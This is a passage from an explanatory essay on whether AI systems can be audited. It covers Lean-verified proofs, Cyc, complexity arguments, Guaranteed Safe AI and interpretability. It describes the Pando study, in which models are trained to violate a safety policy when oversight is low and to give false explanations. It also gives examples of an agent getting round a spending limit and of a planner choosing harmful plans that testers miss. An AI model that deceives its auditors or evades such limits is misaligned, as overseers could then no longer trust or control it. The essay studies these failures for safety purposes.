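| Grading policy | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Judging examples gave better results on every task, though the gains on variable names and the technology policy could be due to chance. None of the candidate patterns for calendar dates was correct, so the right response was to reject them all. Most people who judged examples did, while most of those who read the list chose a wrong pattern or weren't sure. Of the 13 people in the list-only group who regularly used such patterns, none got both the dates and the words with b right. Seeing the candidates as well as the examples made no significant difference, which suggests that the improvement came mostly from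 the examples.

Fifty PICK users, who were not assumed to know linear temporal logic (LTL), chose the right LTL formula in 56 per cent of cases. In two earlier studies, trained people got the same three requests right 43 and 44 per cent of the time. But they had to write the formula themselves, whereas PICK's users chose from three to nine candidates, one of which was always correct. The difference in success rates was also statistically clear for only one of the three requests. The result shows that people who can't read a formula can help to choose one, but not that they check specifications better than experts.

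Other tools replace the person with more AI. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates English requests into a version of LTL for finite runs. Language models write several candidate formulas, the program generates example sequences, and other models judge which sequences fit the request. The candidates are then corrected based on these judgments. Once they need few corrections and at least two are close in meaning, the program returns the one closest to the rest.

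Judging examples is easier than writing a complete formula, for language models as well as people. But Prasad and colleagues object that checking AI output with AI doesn't help when the request was wrong, or when the models have learned people's misconceptions from their training data. An AI judge may well detect a missing "always" from a sequence in which the car hits someone at the tenth step. But it can only guess that the person who wrote "stop at stop signs" also wanted the car to drive on afterwards, unless the request includes this.

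### Proofs that nobody has to read

Mathematicians now face much the same division of labour with proofs written by AI. People and AI models can write both a theorem and its proof in the programming language Lean, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from what came before. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long, so reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

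Nobody had to read it to find out whether it was correct. A day later, the people who develop Lean and its standard library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had established:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
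2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that other people had written in different programming languages.

Computers did nearly all the work on the last three. The first needs people to read the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses and the axioms it assumes. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, that means reading about twenty lines for the whole release, which also proves several related theorems.

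#### The statement

In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

The exception for −2, −4, −6 and so on is essential, because the zeta function is zero at all those numbers and their real part isn't 1/2. The condition s ≠ 1 was missing when the mathematician David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, and two colleagues pointed out the problem. The zeta function has no value at 1, but in Lean every function has a value everywhere and dividing by zero gives zero, so Lean's ζ(1) is a mathematically meaningless number, about −0.977. If that number had been 0, the formal statement would have been false whether or not the hypothesis is true. It isn't 0, so the omission was harmless, but it took people who knew both the mathematics and Lean to see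 the risk.

People discover many misstatements because they cannot prove them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and any attempted proof will fail.

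A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. Suppose someone requires the numbers to be positive but also adds the condition c ≤ a. Then aⁿ + bⁿ is always larger than cⁿ, and the theorem has a one-line proof. The kernel would accept that proof, much as the prover accepted the ambulance whose network never reported a pedestrian. A reader has to notice that the extra condition makes the theorem trivial.

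#### The definitions

A statement can also look right while its symbols mean something else. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example that redefines + on the natural numbers as multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. Lean's kernel correctly accepts the proof, because 1 × 0 is 0, but Lean still prints the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0". This is the reason for comparing the theorem with a separate copy of the statement that relies only on Mathlib.

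Reviewers need to read only a few lines to check the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already had a carefully checked definition of the zeta function. But according to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. For a recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions for the sporadic groups.

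The author argues that the proof itself is the best evidence that these definitions are correct. The classification is a complete list of certain objects, so an error in defining one of them would probably make the theorem false and unprovable. This argument is good for such an exact theorem but weak for most safety requirements, which a badly designed system can satisfy in many ways. Mathematicians also agree on what a finite simple group is, but there is no such agreement on how to define people, roads and harm, as proposals to build AI systems around formally verified models of the world would require.

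#### The axioms and the checker

Someone could also make a theorem easy to prove by adding it, or something equally strong, as an axiom. Lean can list every axiom a proof uses, so an auditor can check for this in a minute. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found only Lean's three standard axioms in Alpöge's proof.

The checker itself may have a bug. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because it exploited a bug in the kernel. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* records that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction, and that the developers had a fix an hour after the report.

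A bug like this is serious, since anything can be proved from a contradiction. But a false proof would pass only if every checker used on it had a fault that let it through. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof also come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. Another, written independently in Rust, checked the entire proof in under half an hour. An error is now much more likely to come from a misread statement than from the kernel.

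#### What "checked in Lean" covers

The phrase "checked in Lean" may apply to only part of a result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 whose theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A reader who saw the code beside the paper could easily assume that a computer had checked the main result.

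In December 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes that one such sphere exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture, but doesn't cover the papers' further result that there are infinitely many. The Lean proof also uses a different argument from the main paper. Morrison, whose earlier research the main paper builds on, has started a project to write a Lean proof of the main paper's argument too (*The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, 2026).

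#### Knowing that it is true without knowing why

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, accepts results checked in Lean but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). On this view, people don't know a theorem is true until they have studied the proof and convinced themselves. The comparison is only partly fair, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check and anyone who doubts one checker can write another, which isn't possible with an expert's word.

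Friedman's point is stronger when the question is why a theorem is true. As Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Riemann proof came with a four-page note and no paper, so readers had 17 million lines of code and almost no explanation. Like the million-row lookup table, the proof is easy to audit with the right tool, but only for the question that tool answers. Access to every line hardly helps someone who wants to learn the idea behind the proof.

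A software auditor usually cares less about the idea behind a proof than about what the proof leaves out. In a version of the compression library zlib with a proof of correctness, one bug was in the runtime, the software that executes the program, and another was in a parser that the proof didn't cover. The verified code still did what the specification required. An auditor with a Lean proof about the car's controller would likewise have to check the camera network, the brakes and the software that connects them.

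## Whether readable structure can survive in general-purpose systems

The driving rule needs only two conditions because few factors determine whether a car should stop at a crossing. Systems that grade arthritis or price flats also have narrow tasks. A general-purpose system must handle almost any request, and several writers on AI safety doubt that any such system can be readable. Others think engineers could keep it readable by restricting how they build it, or could at least keep its goals readable.

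### The argument from the world's complexity

A commenter on Cole Wyeth's essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025) asks whether the source code of a future AI would contain facts like "tires are usually black".

1. A general-purpose system must know an enormous number of such facts, along with their exceptions. Some tyres aren't black, and black ones look brown when they are muddy.
2. Either people write these facts into the system or a learning algorithm finds them.
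3. If people write them, the code becomes so long and complicated that nobody can read it.
4. If an algorithm learns them, the algorithm may be short and clear, but it produces a vast structure whose parts nobody has named.

The fourth step applies to any notation. Suppose the learned structure is a causal graph with 100 billion arrows, and one of them joins node 48,201,977 to node 6,340,112 with a strength of 0.03. A reader learns no more from that arrow than from a weight in a neural network. Wentworth makes the same point in the argument about labels, using a graph of five nodes.

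### Four decades of writing facts by hand

Cyc is the most ambitious attempt to have people write the facts. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, wanted a computer to have the common sense that authors take for granted in their readers. Lenat (1995) gives examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) reports that after four decades and 2,000 person-years of work, Cyc had tens of millions of hand-written assertions.

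Cyc's staff looked for missing knowledge in ordinary sentences. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but it would refer to the barn if "head" were replaced with "roof". To work this out, a computer needs to know that horses have heads and barns have roofs. The staff then made each fact as general as they could, so "horses have heads" became "animals have heads". This greatly reduced the number of rules they had to write. For example, Cyc would have needed about 100 million separate rules to keep 10,000 kinds of living thing apart. The staff, instead, wrote one rule saying that two groups in the biological classification have no members in common unless one belongs to the other.

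Cyc's explanations of particular answers are very readable. Lenat and Marcus ask whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc's style of reasoning produces a chain that anyone can follow: a daughter is a child, people love their children, a first step is an achievement, an achievement by someone you love makes you happy, and happy people smile. Each inference comes with the source of the fact it relies on. A reader can easily dispute an individual inference, for example by objecting that some parents cry.

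Checking all of Cyc is much harder. Reading 30 million assertions at ten seconds each would take one person more than 40 working years. Even then, the reader wouldn't know what follows from them, because a single step of reasoning can produce tens of billions of new conclusions. Most assertions are also only usually true. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, and if each step had an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, all hundred would be right only 37 per cent of the time.

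The need for speed also made Cyc harder to audit. Its general theorem prover could in principle work directly on the readable assertions, but it timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team quietly switched it off about a decade before 2023. Cyc now relies on over 1,100 specialised reasoners, some of which store the same knowledge again in a faster form. An auditor who reads an assertion therefore has to trust that the fast copy matches it.

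Liu estimates in *Cyc* that the system cost $200 million and finds no evidence that it ever became generally intelligent. One secretive company's failure doesn't prove that the approach is impossible, and the labour would now be much cheaper because AI models could write the assertions. But no program could check an assertion such as "tyres are usually black" the way Lean's kernel checks a proof. XCON's engineers had trouble keeping a few thousand rules up to date, even though the rules covered only computer parts.

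### When a program learns the facts

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn argues that neural networks are hard to interpret because of what their training data requires them to represent, not because of the huge grids of numbers that lead many people in AI safety to call them "giant inscrutable matrices". A network trained on images needs detectors for lines, curves, eyes and faces, and one trained on all human text needs some representation of everything people write about. So 1a3orn predicts that any model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 will be hard to interpret at first, whatever its design.

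1a3orn thinks general intelligence probably requires a system made of many simple connected units, and the essay also argues that matrices may be the most readable system of this kind. A computer stores every weight exactly and does the calculations in a fixed order. In a brain, neurons fire at irregular times, and measuring the strength of a single connection can be a major undertaking.

Nobody has built a readable model as capable as GPT-4, so this prediction is untested. It is convincing about how much such a model must contain, but less convincing about how hard the contents must be to read. The fever-and-cough program, for example, became much harder to judge without its variable names. Engineers can maintain programs with millions of lines that no single person has read, such as the physics engines in computer games, because people divided them into parts with known purposes. There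 is no reason to expect a learning algorithm to divide its results this way unless someone makes it do so.

Wyeth thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until "eventually it looks like noise". This counts against the hope that researchers could write a short, beautiful algorithm for intelligence and understand it completely. Today's language models are also complex, even though the algorithms used to train them are fairly simple.

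One of Wyeth's reasons comes from data compression. If a file contains a visible pattern, a program can describe the pattern once and shorten the file. A file that no program can shorten has no such patterns, so it looks random. If understanding the world means compressing what one knows about it, a system that understands a great deal will look random from the outside.

Wyeth's argument is a good reason to expect unreadable results from a system under strong pressure to be compact. But readable text is full of repetition, and a designer with storage to spare can keep it. The argument therefore shows that readability makes a system larger, and probably also slower, as Cyc's duplicate copies suggest. It doesn't rule out a system that is both capable and readable.

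### What Legg's theorem implies

Wyeth also relies on a theorem from Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*. A predictor here is a program that reads the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next symbol. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor p, written K(p), is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses. The theorem is:

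if p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less, then K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that is the same for every n and p.

The proof starts with any predictor p and a second program that runs p and always outputs the opposite of its guess. p is wrong every time, so it can't learn the sequence this program produces. The program consists of p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c, where c covers the extra instructions. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have a complexity greater than n, so K(p) + c must also be greater than n.

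Two other results in Legg's paper show that a system can predict some complicated worlds without being complicated itself. A predictor that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however complicated its beginning. A single short predictor can also learn every sequence that a program can generate reasonably fast, meaning that from some point on the program takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth symbol. This predictor tries all programs up to a certain length and predicts using one that fits the data so far.

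That limit is extremely high. For the hundredth symbol it allows 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take about 40,000 years on a machine that does a billion billion steps per second. Legg points out that the sequences only a complex predictor can learn are therefore practically impossible to compute. The colour of tyres isn't one of those sequences. The short predictor is also far too slow to use in practice. So the theorem by itself doesn't show that a useful AI system must be complicated.

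A simpler calculation better supports the first step of the complexity argument. Suppose a system has to answer a million yes-or-no questions, whose answers are unrelated, without consulting an outside source. There are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible sets of answers, so the system needs about a million bits to record the right one, whatever notation it uses. But those bits could be stored in a table that anyone can read line by line. A telephone directory also has no short description, and people easily used it to answer the one question it was designed for.

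Complexity in Legg's sense therefore limits how short a full description can be. It does not determine whether a person can understand a given part of that description or whether a program can search the description for violations of a rule.

Legg also proves that, beyond some level of complexity n, a consistent formal system can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, although such predictors exist. Legg estimates that this limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system, and concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. But the limit applies to proofs that a system is extremely capable. An engineer can still prove that a filter blocks a certain action, because that proof doesn't depend on what the network behind the filter has learned.

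### Restricting the methods of construction

People who build secure software have a reply to the complexity argument. They restrict themselves from the start to methods that make it easy to prove a program safe, rather than writing it by any convenient method and trying to prove it safe afterward.

It can be hard to tell whether even a short program always stops. For example, a program might start with a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, otherwise multiply it by three and add one, and repeat this until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before reaching 1. The Collatz conjecture is that this program stops for every starting number, and mathematicians have not settled it despite decades of work. A program that uses only loops with a fixed number of repetitions always stops, but some useful programs are awkward or impossible to write that way.

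On this view, asking whether people can interpret 100 billion learned numbers is like asking whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. People may be unable to answer the question for a system that training happened to produce, even if a carefully built system with similar abilities would be easy to check.

Grosse (2019), in *Security at extreme scales*, applies this thinking to the systems that control nuclear weapons. Sceptics should be able to verify that these systems are secure without relying on their good record so far. Grosse thinks the systems must become "many orders of magnitude smaller" to make this possible, whether measured by lines of code, dependencies or authors.

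Nuclear command systems can shrink because they only have to pass on a few kinds of order, and only from authorized people. If the first step of the complexity argument is right, a general-purpose AI can't shrink nearly as much without losing knowledge it needs. Restricted construction is therefore easiest to apply to a small component with a precisely defined job, such as the software that decides whether an AI agent may make a payment. Someone who wants the same assurance about the whole system may have to build a less general one, which some supporters of the approach would prefer. Whether competing companies would accept the loss in capability is more a political question than a technical one.

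### Whether a readable version exists to aim for

Another reply to 1a3orn is that if interpretability researchers can recover the algorithm a network has learned, then that algorithm has a readable form. Engineers could, in principle, write it directly and skip the network. Training finds the algorithm by blind trial and adjustment, so people who understood the subject might even need fewer steps. The idea has some precedent in chess, where for decades programmers wrote the rules that programs used to judge a position. Those programs were very strong before neural networks overtook them.

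An explicit form of a system can exist even if no one can find it or read it. Many neural networks are built from units that are either on or off for a given input, and for each on-off pattern the network just computes a weighted sum. A decision tree can therefore reproduce such a network exactly, with a route for each pattern. Three units give at most eight patterns, but 300 units could give as many as 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits. A tree that large is useless to a reader, even though its notation is familiar.

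Interpretability researchers hope for a compact account of what the network computes, which would be much better than this tree. If one exists, the practical way to get it may be to train the network and then translate it. This could produce a readable system, but whether it does depends on how well people can read networks. No one has yet shown that people can build a readable general-purpose system directly from their own understanding.

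### Readable goals beside an unreadable world model

A more modest proposal accepts that nobody will read most of the system. The world model, which predicts what will happen if the system acts, may have to be enormous. The goals might still fit on a page. Suppose a planner for a delivery robot chooses the plan with the highest value:

value of a plan = sum over possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome × score of the outcome)

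A learned network supplies the probabilities. An engineer writes the score:

score = parcels delivered − 1,000 × people hurt

This goal takes very little effort to audit, yet it affects every decision. Few other designs would let a reviewer learn so much about a system so quickly. If the engineer changes 1,000 to 10,000, the planner becomes more cautious everywhere, without retraining. A reviewer can also see at once that the goal gives no weight to damaged parcels.

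"People hurt" refers to something in the world, and the planner relies on the learned model to judge which predicted outcomes include a hurt person. Applying the goal therefore still depends on the unreadable part of the system. This is the grounding problem again, except that a planner actively searches for plans with high scores.

Searching through many plans makes a model's small errors more dangerous. Suppose a robot's planner compares a million plans, of which 10,000 would hurt someone, and its model recognises 99.9 per cent of the harmful ones. It misses ten. A tester who picked plans at random would need to try about 100,000 to find one of them. But if harmful plans are faster, for instance because they cut through a playground, those ten may well rank near the top of the planner's list, and the planner could then choose one that the tester was unlikely to see.

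The model may also lack a concept that the goal needs. For example, its concept of "hurt" might cover broken bones but not a frightened child. Or its concepts may be right but its predictions wrong, such as a prediction that people will jump out of the robot's way. A reviewer will find none of these faults in the line that defines the score.

A readable goal still reduces the reviewer's work. If the goal contains only the terms "parcel delivered" and "person hurt", the reviewer can test those concepts first and doesn't have to examine everything the network has learned about music or tyres. The network's predictions about those concepts remain hard to check, because almost anything it has learned might affect them.

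Permissions can avoid much of this difficulty. "The agent may spend at most £500 a day" refers to a number in a bank's records, and "The agent may not delete files in this folder" refers to commands and file names. Ordinary software can enforce both without relying on the learned model to interpret them. A reviewer can therefore check the permissions completely, however large the model is.

Such permissions cover only what ordinary software can measure. An engineer can't write "the agent must not mislead customers" as a permission of this kind, because someone or something has to judge what counts as misleading. An agent might also get around a £500 spending limit by persuading a customer to pay for something instead. The readable part can therefore be entirely sound and still fail to prevent most of the harm.

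### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) is the most developed proposal for combining powerful AI with readable mathematics. It describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper also argues that developers of systems above some threshold of risk or capability should have to show that those systems are safe, as makers of other safety-critical systems already do.

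The world model must be open to audit, because the proof is only as good as the model. If the model leaves out the fact that people slip on ice, a robot may knock someone over in icy weather despite a valid proof that it never will. The proposal therefore requires a readable world model as well as readable goals, although the world model is the hardest part to keep readable according to the complexity argument.

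Auditing a mathematical model may be realistic in a limited domain. Engineers already have good equations for aircraft and electricity networks, and a proof can allow for the uncertainty in those equations. It is harder to see how a person could audit a model of everything a general-purpose assistant might affect, including what its users will believe after talking to it.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up this programme under the name Safeguarded AI. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, and to give AI the kind of quantitative guarantees that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. AI would help experts in each field build the mathematical models. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes work on a language for these models and specifications. The language's definition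 alone would be about as long as a dissertation. An auditor would have to understand the language, or trust someone who did, before reading any model written in it.

The revised *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* gives the tooling work a more general purpose. ARIA is now building an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified artifacts quickly and in large numbers. One of its research questions is still how to widen the range of systems that people can formally model and write safety specifications for.

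This change makes sense given how good AI models have become at writing proofs. If agents can produce verified software with little effort, engineers can use restricted construction for many more components. But that doesn't make it easier to decide whether a specification is right. The people who failed to notice losing plans in capture the flag had only one short formula to read, and agents could produce thousands for people to check.

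### Reading the networks themselves

The advantage of a hybrid's readable part also depends on how well people can read ordinary neural networks. 1a3orn notes that by 2023, researchers had found single neurons that responded to Pokémon or to Catholicism, and had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In 2025, OpenAI researchers went further by restricting how networks were built. They trained small language models with most weights set to zero, so that each neuron had few connections, and could then trace how the models did some simple tasks. Increasing the share of zero weights also made the models less capable.

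Successes like these show that people can read some things in a network, but not whether reading helps an auditor more than questioning the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Pando*. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, each to follow a hidden decision tree. Every input had ten named fields, and each tree used one to four of them.

In one scenario, a model decides whether to violate a safety policy. The true rule might depend on whether oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models learned to explain their true rule, while others learned to give no explanation or to cite a false rule based on entirely different fields, such as whether the user was authorised.

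An AI auditor, built from GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1, was given ten inputs with a model's answers and tried to predict the model's answers to other inputs. In some tests, the auditor also received the output of one tool for looking inside the network. When the model's explanations of its answers were true, they helped the auditor at least as much as any tool did. When the explanations were false or missing, the best tools, which measure how strongly each input field affects the answer, raised accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, which try to split a network's activity into separate concepts, gave no reliable benefit, and neither did a method for tracing circuits.

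The gain was therefore at most about 0.05 under the definition of auditability used for readable components. In a hybrid system, the same tree would be written out with no more than 15 tests, and an AI auditor could apply it to every remaining input with hardly any errors. So an explicit component has a very large advantage when the rule is short and uses named fields.

The experiment favours hybrids in one way, because the ten fields had been defined in advance and their names always matched their meanings. It also does not establish the limits of interpretability, because the model was small and the auditor saw only ten answers. With a few thousand answers, the auditor could probably have worked out such a small tree without any tool. An automated search for better methods found only modest improvements in 78 experiments, but it lasted about a day.

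As tools for interpreting neural networks improve, hybrids will lose some of their advantage in explaining why a system gave a particular answer. They should keep their advantage in showing what a system can never do, because a filter in ordinary software gives a stronger guarantee than any description of a network's usual behaviour. Reviewers can already read the delivery robot's goal easily, but they lack a reliable way to find out what its network classifies as a hurt person, and the same tools would help with that.
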